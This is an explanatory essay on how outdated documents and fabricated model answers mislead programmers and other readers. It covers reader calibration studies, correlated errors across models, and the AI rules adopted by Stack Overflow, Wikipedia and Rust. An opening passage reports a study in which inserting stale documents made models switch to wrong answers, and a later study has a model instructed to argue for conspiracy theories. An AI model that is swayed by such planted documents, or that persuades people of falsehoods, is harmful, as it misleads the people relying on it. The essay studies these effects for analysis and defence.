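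The documents a search tool finds may also be outdated. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform rules where the right answer had changed. They took questions that a model answered correctly by itself, added a short document with the old answer, and counted how often the model switched to a wrong answer. With no instruction to trust the document, a Qwen model switched on 37% of the questions and a Llama model on 30%. When instructed to follow the document, they switched on 75% and 66%.

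The lower figures matter more, because a model told to follow a document is arguably right to do so. But they come from only about 50 questions per model, and the models were given a single short statement, whereas a real search would return several longer pages. The models resisted outdated documents about software better than those about medicine. They also followed current documents in 97–100% of trials, so distrusting documents in general would mean losing a lot of good information.

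Publication dates were of limited help. In a test with 50 of the cases, Ahmed and colleagues kept the old document the same and changed only the date of the question. The models' answers changed only modestly. When the researchers added a statement of when the old advice had stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched correctly in all 50 cases, and the larger Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format.

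This suggests that dates like the ones Google puts on its documents are less useful when the readers are models. A review date shows how old a page is, but not whether it is still correct. The warning "Applies to version 1 only" would be more useful, but the author of the version 1 manual couldn't have known when `timeout` would disappear. Somebody has to add the warning after the change, and a person who remembers to do that could usually correct the page as well.

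Search tools have a similar difficulty because they commonly rank pages by how closely their meaning matches the question. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out that a policy with a 30-day limit and its 60-day replacement match almost equally well. It cites a version-tracking system that answered 90% of questions correctly, compared with 58% for an ordinary search. The newest page isn't always the right one either. In an example from *BeyondSWE* (2026), an agent repairing a project that ran on an old version of the Django web framework searched for a newer setting without checking which version was installed.

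### Old manuals mistaken for hallucination

The Content Wrangler's *AI Didn't Create Documentation Debt — It Exposed It* describes a company whose AI assistant guides engineers through security breaches. The assistant gave several harmful instructions during real incidents, and the company's engineers first assumed that the model was hallucinating. When they compared its answers with the documents it had retrieved, they found that the errors came from the documents. One answer used a parameter that the developers had retired months earlier but that a public integration guide still listed. In another case, the assistant told a customer to turn on an encryption setting that the company had phased out. The reasons for that change were recorded only in a chat between two engineers who had since left.

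A third answer directed a customer to a login bypass that somebody had built for a sales demonstration and never removed. That error came from leftover code, not an old manual. The article is also secondhand, does not name the client, and appears on a site about technical writing, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. It does illustrate how the engineers could correct the retired parameter for every later reader by editing the guide, which would not have helped with a parameter the model had invented.

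The article puts much of the blame on the recent retirement of an experienced reviewer who used to notice when something looked wrong. People reading the old guide might have asked her about it, but the assistant turned the same text directly into an instruction.

### Generated documentation ages too

Models now write much of the documentation that other models read. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, examined 33,097 sets of code changes that agents proposed on GitHub and found that 41.5% changed documentation. In a separate collection of 557 working sessions, agents wrote or edited documents 1,401 times and consulted them 1,615 times. They never saw an agent explicitly use a document to check whether code was right, though their records wouldn't show every such check.

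A model's description of a function can be accurate when written and become false when a programmer renames something. It is then outdated in the same sense as the version 1 manual. *EA-Graph* (2026) describes this happening to the notes that agents leave for later sessions. An agent verifies that some code matches a reference and records the result. Later, one value in the reference changes. The program still runs and no file is missing, so nothing signals that the note is now false.

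Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, followed a personal collection of documents and scripts that three AI agents edited daily for six weeks. Of 118 recorded failures, 48 were cases of outdated documentation and 20 were cases of agents stating wrong facts. The comparison is rough because 35 of the 48 were found on a single day of checking, and the two categories can be hard to separate. Each new automatic check stopped one form of outdated text, but another form appeared within nine days.

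Models can help with the checking. In the same study, a single review by Claude Sonnet 5.5 found on average half of 47 known outdated statements, and at least 93% of what it reported was correct. The test probably favoured the model, because an earlier AI review had found 22 of the 47.

Generated documents can also enter the training text of later models. Gao and Chen did not measure how often this happens, which would be hard to do from outside the companies that train models. If a model invents `max_wait` and somebody publishes its answer in a README, the next model may learn the name from that page. The second model's error would then be inherited rather than fabricated, even though the wording would be exactly the same. If enough people tried `max_wait` that the library's developers later decided to support it, the README would become correct without anyone editing it.

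## Experiments on how readers judge confident text

If somebody copies `max_wait` from a model's answer into a README, the next programmer who reads it has to decide whether to believe it. Researchers have mostly studied such decisions with quiz questions and health claims, not software manuals. Calibration and discrimination matter here too, but as measures of the reader's confidence in the text.

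### What readers infer from a model's wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) recorded the probabilities that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o assigned to their own answers. Across six experiments, they showed 301 people the answers and the models' explanations, but not the probabilities. Each person estimated how likely each of 40 answers was to be right.

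When readers saw the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were worse calibrated than the models' own probabilities. On multiple-choice questions, this was mainly because readers were too confident. Readers were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, scoring 0.59–0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75–0.78 for the models' internal confidence.

The models therefore had useful information that was missing from their wording. The researchers then had the models begin their explanations with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and varied the length. Readers' confidence closely followed these phrases, but readers were also more confident in long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) than in short ones (24 to 34 words). The extra words didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was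 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers with only a statement of certainty, not a meaningful difference.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the phrase matched the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' calibration and discrimination both improved. However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell readers which answer is better. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

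The choice of questions may partly explain the overconfidence. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. Readers who expected the chatbot to do as well as usual would look overconfident on this set, just as Gigerenzer's participants did on questions that researchers had picked. This affects the finding on discrimination less. Most participants also lacked expertise in the subjects, and the models are now old.

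Better wording could help only to a limited extent, because models are also not very good at spotting their own errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier tests and finds that models' discrimination, meaning their ability to tell their right answers from their wrong ones, is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In one of its examples, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers means discarding more than half of its right answers.

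### Fluent errors

An early study found that good writing could keep programmers from noticing errors. Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University compared ChatGPT's answers to 517 Stack Overflow questions with answers people had posted. They reported in 2024 that 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained incorrect information and 77% were wordy. Twelve programmers who compared the two sets of answers still preferred ChatGPT's 35% of the time, because they were thorough and well written, and overlooked the misinformation in them 39% of the time. The group was small, and ChatGPT has improved greatly since. The 39% also doesn't measure how well the programmers could tell correct answers from incorrect ones, since a programmer who distrusted every answer would overlook nothing.

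Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands varied both the fluency and the accuracy of chatbots, and found that users rated an eloquent chatbot that gave incorrect information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information (*ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*). This doesn't prove that users missed the errors, since they may have marked the chatbot down for some of them but given it as much credit for its style. A rating of a whole chatbot also can't show whether users know which of its statements are wrong.

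Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar gave 477 people false health information from what they described as a new AI assistant. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. This held even for absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Because all the information was false, any increase in trust made readers' calibration worse, and the experiment couldn't measure how well they discriminated between true and false claims.

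Some participants also saw a warning icon or a button for checking the answer. Nearly half of those who had a button clicked it, and trust fell only among them. People who chose to check may have been more sceptical to begin with, so checking may not explain the whole difference.

In *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its hallucinations, so a friendly style doesn't always make people more gullible.

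Warnings can also help readers tell genuine answers from false ones, rather than only making them more suspicious of both. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had 419 people rate the truthfulness of genuine answers and answers with minor or major hallucinations. On average, people rated the genuine answers highest and the major hallucinations lowest. A warning about hallucinations lowered their ratings of false answers without significantly lowering those of genuine ones.

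In a conversation, false arguments can be about as persuasive as true ones. In four experiments, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*) had 3,996 Americans talk with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They instructed the model to argue either for the theory or against it. Average belief changed substantially in both directions, and people trusted AI more after it had argued for the conspiracy. But arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the effect of the false arguments. The model was misleading people because it had been told to, so its falsehoods were more like propaganda than hallucination.

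### Answers in place of "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested how having wrong advice available affects whether people decline to answer when they are unsure. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. The researchers chose details that the web rarely mentions and a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that nearly always got them wrong.

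In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions when they had no AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second study, with 812 people, also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten for each wrong one.

| | No AI, no payment | AI, no payment | No AI, payment | AI, payment |
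|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| Answered correctly | 28% | 10% | 33% | 17% |
| Average confidence | 29.6 | 75.9 | 37.7 | 73.5 |

Without AI or payment, average confidence was close to the share of correct answers. With AI, average confidence was about 76%, but only about 10% of answers were correct. The group with AI answered more questions but got fewer correct, so some people must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

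Payment made people consult the AI slightly less often and improved their accuracy, but had little effect on their confidence in its answers. In the last experiment, the AI's advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines. Without payment, people declined to answer 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI.

These results show very poor calibration, but they can't show whether people can tell good advice from bad, because there was almost no good advice. The average confidence of 76% might be reasonable for someone who has found chatbots right about three-quarters of the time. Newer models such as GPT-5.5 often got the same film questions right, apart from the hardest one. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether people would stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent if the advice were usually correct.

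Advice does not always raise confidence. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), people answered questions about videos with or without AI help. Their confidence was almost the same either way, although helpful AI made them much more accurate when they had not watched the relevant part. In another condition, people who had not watched that part were often wrong but still about as confident, so unchanged confidence can be misleading too.

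### Help that removes useful disagreement

Advice that is usually right raises a different problem. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including factual questions, puzzles and questions about whether an AI agent's plan was safe. They compared the most common answer among three people with the answer a Claude Sonnet model gave by itself.

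Some groups had no help. Others saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason but no indication of which was Sonnet's top answer.

| Questions | Groups right without help | Groups right with help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet wrong (about 1,370) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Sonnet right (about 2,580) | 76% | 84% |
| All 3,957 | 62.5% | 61.7% |

The groups with Sonnet's help gave about 220 fewer right answers where Sonnet was wrong and about 190 more where it was right, so total accuracy hardly changed. It is slightly misleading to say that AI help reduced the share of AI errors that people "caught", because the groups without help never saw Sonnet's answers. They just got some questions right that Sonnet got wrong.

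People often chose a wrong answer even when the right one was on the screen. On a set of questions about deception, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong but another listed answer was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, which is worse than picking at random from three answers. They couldn't have been deferring to Sonnet's ranking, since they didn't see it. Perhaps the reasons given for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or people and the model were prone to the same mistake.

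The researchers also tested a method in which Gemini divided each question into parts and gave people the uncertain ones. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of factual questions, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

Here too, improving calibration did not necessarily improve discrimination. When the researchers used agreement within a group to measure its confidence, discrimination was 0.64, compared with 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence. Rescaling the confidence scores improved overall calibration but did not reliably help a program decide whether to trust the people or the model. Across 260 combinations of data and method, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using whichever source was better.

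The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers recruited the groups in separate studies and can't show that they assigned people at random. On factual questions, the Sonnet used for comparison could search the web, but the Sonnet that helped people could not. That may partly explain why Sonnet's help lowered accuracy on one set of these questions by 26 percentage points. The researchers also didn't record whether people without help searched the web.

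The study supplies the case-by-case evidence that Microsoft's comparison with physicians lacked. On 22% of the questions, both Sonnet and the groups without help were wrong. If their errors were unrelated, that figure would be about 13%, so many of the same questions were hard for both people and the model. But the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than either model's did with people's. When groups had Sonnet's help, the share of questions that both got wrong rose to about 28%.

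### How the two results fit together

In both studies, people tended to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on how often it was right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, showing people Sonnet's candidates added 7.3 percentage points where Sonnet was right and took away 16.1 where it was wrong. If Sonnet is right on a share *a* of the questions and these two effects stay the same, total accuracy changes by:

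7.3*a* − 16.1(1 − *a*)

The result is zero when *a* is about 0.69. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the questions, which gives a predicted loss of 0.8 points, the same as the observed loss. If the model were always wrong, the predicted loss would be 16 points. Marcoccia's model was almost always wrong, and accuracy in that study fell by 18 points without payment. The close match is partly luck, because the two studies used different questions and one used groups of three.

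For a model that is right 95% of the time, the same formula gives a gain of about 6 points. People would be better off with the model on average, but on the questions it gets wrong, they would still make more errors than they would have made alone. An organisation that measures only total accuracy would see the improvement but not these extra errors.

Marcoccia and colleagues measured calibration and found that confidence rose while accuracy fell, whereas Shi's separate results for right and wrong model answers are closer to a test of discrimination. If readers could tell good advice from bad, Sonnet's help would have raised their accuracy where it was right without lowering it so much where it was wrong.

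### The same words with a human label

Neither study included a group that received the same wrong answers from a person. Marcoccia and colleagues note that people usually move only about a third of the way towards somebody else's advice, which makes the reliance on AI look unusual. But that figure comes from other tasks, in which people generally already had an opinion. Few people have an opinion about the turtle in *Momo*, and participants might have believed a film fan's website just as readily.

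Experiments that change only the label address the question more directly. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logic of 32 news comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as defending a fear of snakes by appealing to tradition. Depending on the group, the researchers said the comments came from a person, an AI, a person with AI help or an AI with human help, or didn't name a source. People had written all the comments with AI assistance.

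Readers rated sound comments similarly under every label, at an average of 3.84. Fallacious comments averaged 3.35 with the human label, 2.53 with the AI label and 2.40 with no label. The gap between sound and fallacious comments was therefore about 0.5 points with the human label and about 1.3 with the AI label. Readers were worse at telling good reasoning from bad when they thought a person had written it, yet they were about as confident in their ratings with both labels.

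The human label seems to have made readers less careful, while the AI label made them no more careful than no label did. Readers who saw the human label or the label for a person with AI help finished about three minutes sooner. However, a reader can find a fallacy by examining the comment itself, but can't tell from the line `connect(timeout=30)` alone that a developer has renamed the parameter.

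*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) found little difference in how credible people considered texts presented as ChatGPT output, plain text or a Wikipedia page. Such credibility ratings don't measure calibration or discrimination.

In 2023 Giovanni Spitale and colleagues showed 697 people true and false tweets, some written by people and some by GPT-3, without saying which were which. Readers recognised 92% of the false human tweets and 89% of the false GPT-3 tweets as false. They recognised 72% of the true human tweets and 84% of the true GPT-3 tweets as true. Averaging the two rates gives about 82% for human tweets and 87% for GPT-3 tweets, so readers were slightly better at telling true from false when GPT-3 had written the tweets. The false tweets were deliberate disinformation, though, and honest mistakes may be harder to recognise.

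People also judge human confidence poorly in speech. In 1979 Gary Wells, R. C. L. Lindsay and Tamara Ferguson staged thefts and had mock jurors watch the cross-examination of people who had tried to identify the thief. The jurors could not tell accurate witnesses from mistaken ones, and relied heavily on how confident the witnesses seemed. Similarly, the readers in Steyvers's experiments responded to a model's phrases of certainty but could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

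### Dates, versions and authors

Readers can often tell that a manual is outdated from its date or version number. In surveys around 2000, Andrew Flanagin and Miriam Metzger found that internet users said they checked whether information was current more often than they checked an author's qualifications.

People don't always do what they say they do. In a study published in 2002, Gunther Eysenbach and Christian Köhler watched 17 people search for health information online. In separate group discussions, people had said they would judge a site by its source, among other things. But none of the 17 opened a page about who ran a site, and very few could later remember which sites their answers had come from.

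Expert readers can make similar mistakes. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew compared how 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluated websites. Historians and students often stayed on the page and trusted official-looking names and logos. The fact-checkers quickly left the page to find out what others said about the organisation, and reached better conclusions in less time. The sample was small, and the task was to judge who was behind a site, not whether its information was still current.

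In a 2007 experiment with 523 people, Sundar and colleagues varied the source of news items, how recently they had appeared, and how many related articles there were. The source had the strongest effect on credibility. Recency means something different in news than in a manual, because an old story may still be accurate while an old instruction may no longer work.

Timothy Lethbridge, Janice Singer and Andrew Forward reported in 2003 that software engineers often found documentation outdated but still useful. An engineer may therefore be well calibrated, trusting a manual as a whole roughly the right amount, without knowing which lines have become false. The survey did not test whether engineers could identify those lines.

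None of the experiments described here compared a hallucinated text with an outdated one, and none varied the version number on a manual. Researchers could do both by giving programmers three pages that are identical except that one recommends `deadline`, one `timeout` and one `max_wait`. They could vary the date, version and author label, and ask how likely each line is to work in version 2. Programmers who had used version 1 might well trust `timeout` more than `max_wait`, because they remember it working. Their experience would then help them spot the fabricated `max_wait` but make them less likely to doubt the outdated `timeout`.

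## How far a reader should trust each source

When one page recommends `deadline`, another `timeout` and a third `max_wait`, a programmer needs a cue that helps separate true statements from false ones. Statisticians measure the usefulness of a cue by its likelihood ratio, which is how often it appears with true statements divided by how often it appears with false ones. A cue with a ratio of one doesn't help the programmer tell them apart, even if it feels reassuring.

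### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time. When a user repeats the question, the model gives the same answer in 95% of the cases where it was right and 30% of those where it was wrong. Of 1,000 answers, 900 are true and 100 are false, and the model repeats 855 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. About 97% of the repeated answers (855 of 885) are therefore true. When the answer changes, the first one was true about 39% of the time (45 of 115).

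Fluency is not evidence that an answer is true if true and false answers are equally likely to be fluent. If 90% of a source's answers are true, and 98% of both the true and the false answers are fluent, a fluent answer still has a 90% chance of being true.

The same arithmetic works for a manual. Suppose 900 of its 1,000 lines are right for version 2 of the library. The other hypothetical figures are in the table.

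| Cue | Share of true statements with it | Share of false statements with it | Chance of truth with the cue | Chance of truth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model repeats its answer | 95% | 30% | 97% | 39% |
| Fluent prose | 98% | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Page is labelled "version 2" | 80% | 10% | 99% | 67% |
| Someone reviewed the page in the past year | 60% | 20% | 96% | 82% |

To combine cues, a reader can multiply the starting odds of 9 to 1 by each cue's likelihood ratio. The version label has a ratio of 8 and the recent review a ratio of 3, which gives odds of 216 to 1. These odds are too high because the pages with the new label are mostly ones that somebody has just reviewed, so the second cue partly repeats the first. Neither cue helps catch the `deadline=30000` error, which is in a new manual with the right version on the cover.

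The 30% for repeated false answers also combines kinds of error that can repeat at different rates. Suppose that 75 of the 100 false answers are fabrications, which the model repeats 8% of the time, and 25 are inherited errors, which it repeats 96% of the time. It then repeats 6 fabrications and 24 inherited errors, so asking again removes most fabricated names like `max_wait` but very few inherited ones like `timeout`.

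### How much repeated answers are worth in practice

The real ratio can be much lower than in the example. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding 2026), 53 people on a graduate computer science course asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult questions, repeating each one 50 times. On multiple-choice science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. It was therefore consistent in about 83% of the cases where it was right and 71% of those where it was wrong, a ratio of only 1.2. Consistency raised the chance that an answer was right from 48% to 52% for this model, and from 58% to 72% for a smaller model told to reason step by step.

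The models are old and the questions were very hard, so these ratios may not apply to everyday use. In a smaller check with 48 questions, only 20% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's consistent answers were wrong. Part of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 chose the same content for only 56% of the questions. Rephrasing a question is therefore better than repeating it word for word. Schneier and Sanders recommend this for models and point out that people would not put up with it.

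### Cues for documents and for models

| Source | Cue | Why it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | Date | More time allows more changes | Errors present from the start |
| Document | Version | It ties the line to one state of the software | Later changes within that version |
| Document | Change history | It shows whether anyone edited the line after a rename | Edits that corrected only a typo |
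| Document | Named maintainer | Readers can ask and complain | The maintainer may have left |
| Document | Later comments | People who tried the advice report failures | Problems nobody reported |
| Model | Rarity of the fact | Models guess more where training text is thin | Well-known facts that have changed |
| Model | A source the reader can open | The reader can compare it with the claim | The source may be outdated |
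| Model | Repeated answers | Guesses tend to vary | Inherited errors |
| Model | A test the reader can run | The result depends on the software, not on what anyone wrote | Wrong behaviour the test doesn't measure |

Comments are especially useful when they give a reason. Zhang and colleagues found that most comments calling a Stack Overflow answer obsolete included evidence, such as a version number or a link. The mark showing which answer the asker accepted is harder to interpret. Of the answers that commenters called obsolete, 44.1% had the mark, and the researchers found no asker who had moved it to a better answer. To calculate a likelihood ratio, one would also need the share of up-to-date answers that have the mark.

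A lack of objections is weaker evidence that an answer is correct when fewer people are reading it. According to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), programmers asked 1,304 new questions on Stack Overflow in July 2026, compared with 207,000 in March 2014. These figures don't measure corrections, but a site with so few new questions probably also has fewer people correcting old answers. A year-old answer with no objections was therefore probably more reliable in 2014 than it would be now.

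A reader has to check both that a cited source exists and that it supports the claim. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes how staff at Wiki Education, which trains new Wikipedia editors, spot-checked citations to make sure they were real. The organisation has also warned that claims in generated text often can't be verified in the sources cited. Finding a claim on the cited page is therefore a stronger reason to trust the claim than seeing that the page exists.

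A test also has to measure the right thing. `connect(deadline=30000)` can run without an error whether or not the unit is seconds. A programmer can find out the unit by setting `deadline=30`, connecting to an address that never answers, and timing the wait.

Some signs of reliability become less useful as writing gets easier. The developers of the programming language Rust used to take a polished, well-tested code contribution as a sign of effort and understanding. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, says that they no longer can. Some contributors also offered the command `git diff --check` as proof that they had checked their work, but it mostly detects stray spaces, so wrong code passes about as easily as right code.

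### Asking a second model

A reader can catch a fabrication by asking a second model the same question. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles and years, all wrong. A reader who compared any two answers would have known that at least one was wrong.

Agreement between models is less informative, because they often make the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge the same claims. If they accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share of false claims that both accept is:

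*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are unrelated, both accept the same false claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.26, this rises to about 3.3%. The second model then misses a third of the falsehoods that got past the first, instead of a tenth.

The 0.26 is the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured between models from different families, using verdicts they read from the models' internal activity. Within families it was 0.36. But switching families reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity the share rose slightly. The second model's accuracy matters more than who made it. When the researchers used the models' written verdicts instead, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.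 Each claim in that test was paired with its opposite, so half were false, and the figure would be lower in ordinary use.

Readers can test a model by asking it about incompatible claims in separate conversations, such as whether `deadline` counts seconds and whether it counts milliseconds. If it says yes to both, at least one answer is wrong, and readers don't need a manual to know that. The method can't catch a model that consistently gives the same wrong unit.

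Adding more models doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other. If the errors of *k* models have an average correlation of *φ*, the models are worth about *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Here *φ* was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 2.2 votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. By the same measure, people's votes were worth 5.8. However, answers were marked right if they matched what most of 100 people had chosen, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the models' errors were debatable.

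Tests with clearer answers support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though a reader may not know in advance which model is best. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but a reader couldn't tell from the vote which one. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, though that is only 17 problems. No method that picks one of the models' answers could therefore score above 94.8% on that set.

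*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and cites earlier work that found a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The people answered different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. An election upset, for example, makes most forecasters, human or model, wrong in the same direction.

Models probably share errors partly because they learn from similar text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate. Two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

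Two manuals can share an error because one was copied from the other. If `connect(timeout=30)` was copied this way, both manuals recommend `timeout` whether or not it still works. The second manual's agreement, like fluent prose, is then no evidence that the advice is correct. Similarly, physicists copied the same misprinted page number 78 times, and those copies didn't confirm it. A model trained on the original manual may also add little evidence. The release notes, the library's code or a timed test would be a better second source, because they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

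### When a check is worth the trouble

A check is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent outweighs the effort and expense of checking. That expected harm is the probability of an error, times the share of errors the check would catch, times the harm an unnoticed error would do.

In the earlier example, the invented model's repeated answers are wrong about 3.4% of the time. Suppose a five-minute test would catch 80% of these errors. If an error would waste half an hour, the test would save less than one minute on average and wouldn't be worth running. If an error would waste an eight-hour working day, the test would save about 13 minutes on average and would be worth running.

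Errors that soon become obvious, such as `max_wait`, need less checking than ones like `deadline=30000`, which may go unnoticed until a server stops responding months later. It makes sense to spend most checking time on units, default settings and security advice, where wrong code often runs without an error.

Checks can also stop once the answers clearly agree. In Ding's simulation, this rule needed about 20 answers per question instead of 50 and had the same error rate.

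Anyone who publishes the line should run tests that a single reader could reasonably skip, because an error that wastes half an hour for one reader wastes about 500 hours for a thousand. Websites that depend on volunteers have a different problem, because one person can generate an answer in seconds and someone else has to spend time checking it.

### Rules at Stack Overflow, Wikipedia and Rust

Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT in December 2022, within days of the chatbot's release. Its moderators said that the answers looked plausible but were too often wrong, and that people were posting more of them than knowledgeable volunteers could check. In a Python community discussion, *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*, one participant also warned that recognising a misleading answer can take subject knowledge. Models have become much more accurate since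 2022, which weakens the moderators' first reason. Checking is still a problem, because even a low error rate can produce many errors if people post enough answers.

In 2023 Stack Overflow Inc. told moderators not to act against a post just because it seemed AI-generated. According to a user's summary, *Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, even a positive result from a detection tool was not enough. Moderators went on strike, and in a letter quoted in *Moderation Strike* they called the policy harmful both in "what it allows on the platform" and in how the company introduced it.

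*Unraveling the Impact* compares Stack Overflow with a programming forum on Reddit before and after the original ban. Answers on Stack Overflow became longer and more complex and got more upvotes, but people posted fewer questions and answers, and there seem to have been fewer first-time contributors. Upvotes measure what readers liked, so the study can't show that the answers became more accurate.

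DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* reports that the wider Stack Exchange network began a trial of generated answers while the ban was still in place. The trial hides each answer until people have verified and edited it. This addresses the effort that checking takes, since a volunteer who is too busy can leave an answer hidden without misleading anyone.

In August 2025, English Wikipedia let editors nominate suspected AI-generated articles for rapid deletion. A guideline from 24 November, quoted in Willison (2025), advised against using language models to write new articles from scratch. Many editors saw it as a placeholder, and they replaced it in March 2026 after a discussion among more than 40 editors, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). The new rule prohibits using models to generate or rewrite article content,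 on the stated grounds that generated text often violates Wikipedia's core content policies. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* adds that reports about such text had been overwhelming editors.

Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) describes two exceptions to the ban. Editors may use a model to translate articles. They may also use one to suggest basic corrections to their own writing, if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own, so the facts still come from the editor. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has also warned people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot.

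Five teams in the Rust project adopted rules on AI use for the language's main code repository in 2026. Nelson wrote the policy because the project had 1,281 open proposals and too few reviewers, and because members disagree too much about AI to ban it or allow it freely. Other projects have done one or the other. The project behind Zig, another programming language, bans all AI-generated code and prose, while Nelson quotes a message from a Linux mailing list that describes AI as a tool like any other.

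### Should all text meet the same standard?

One objection to all these rules is that a claim is true or false whoever wrote it. A ban on generated text rejects correct answers along with wrong ones, and a moderator who misjudges the origin of a post punishes an innocent author. *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* (Smith, 2026) argues that projects should enforce quality and accountability without banning the tools. In practice, Stack Overflow's 2023 policy came close to applying a single standard to human and generated posts. In a comment on D.W.'s (2023) answer in *Timeline for Stack Overflow Inc. changes policy regarding enforcement of AI-Generated posts*, a user called Ward said the policy judged generated posts "exactly the same way" as human ones.

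The objection is right that the standard for accepting a claim should not depend on its source. A programmer who wants to be 99% sure before changing a server should want the same confidence whether she is relying on a manual or a model. But she may need different checks to reach it, because the two sources have different error rates and offer different cues about whether a claim is correct. The origin of a text is itself a cue, and it can favour the model. If a current model is right more often than the average person who answers questions on a forum, knowing that a model wrote an answer should raise a reader's confidence in it.

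The usual reply is that people can be held responsible for what they write and can correct it. Nelson complains about contributors who paste a reviewer's questions into a model and paste its replies back. His objection is that the reviewer wants to know what the contributor thinks. A correction to a manual also reaches every later reader, but when a programmer corrects a chatbot, the next user may still get the old answer.

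This reply supports stricter rules for generated text only where somebody maintains the human text. Most people whose Stack Overflow answers became obsolete never corrected them. A company that publishes generated documentation, tests each example and answers bug reports offers more accountability than the abandoned version 1 manual, even though a person wrote and once understood the manual.
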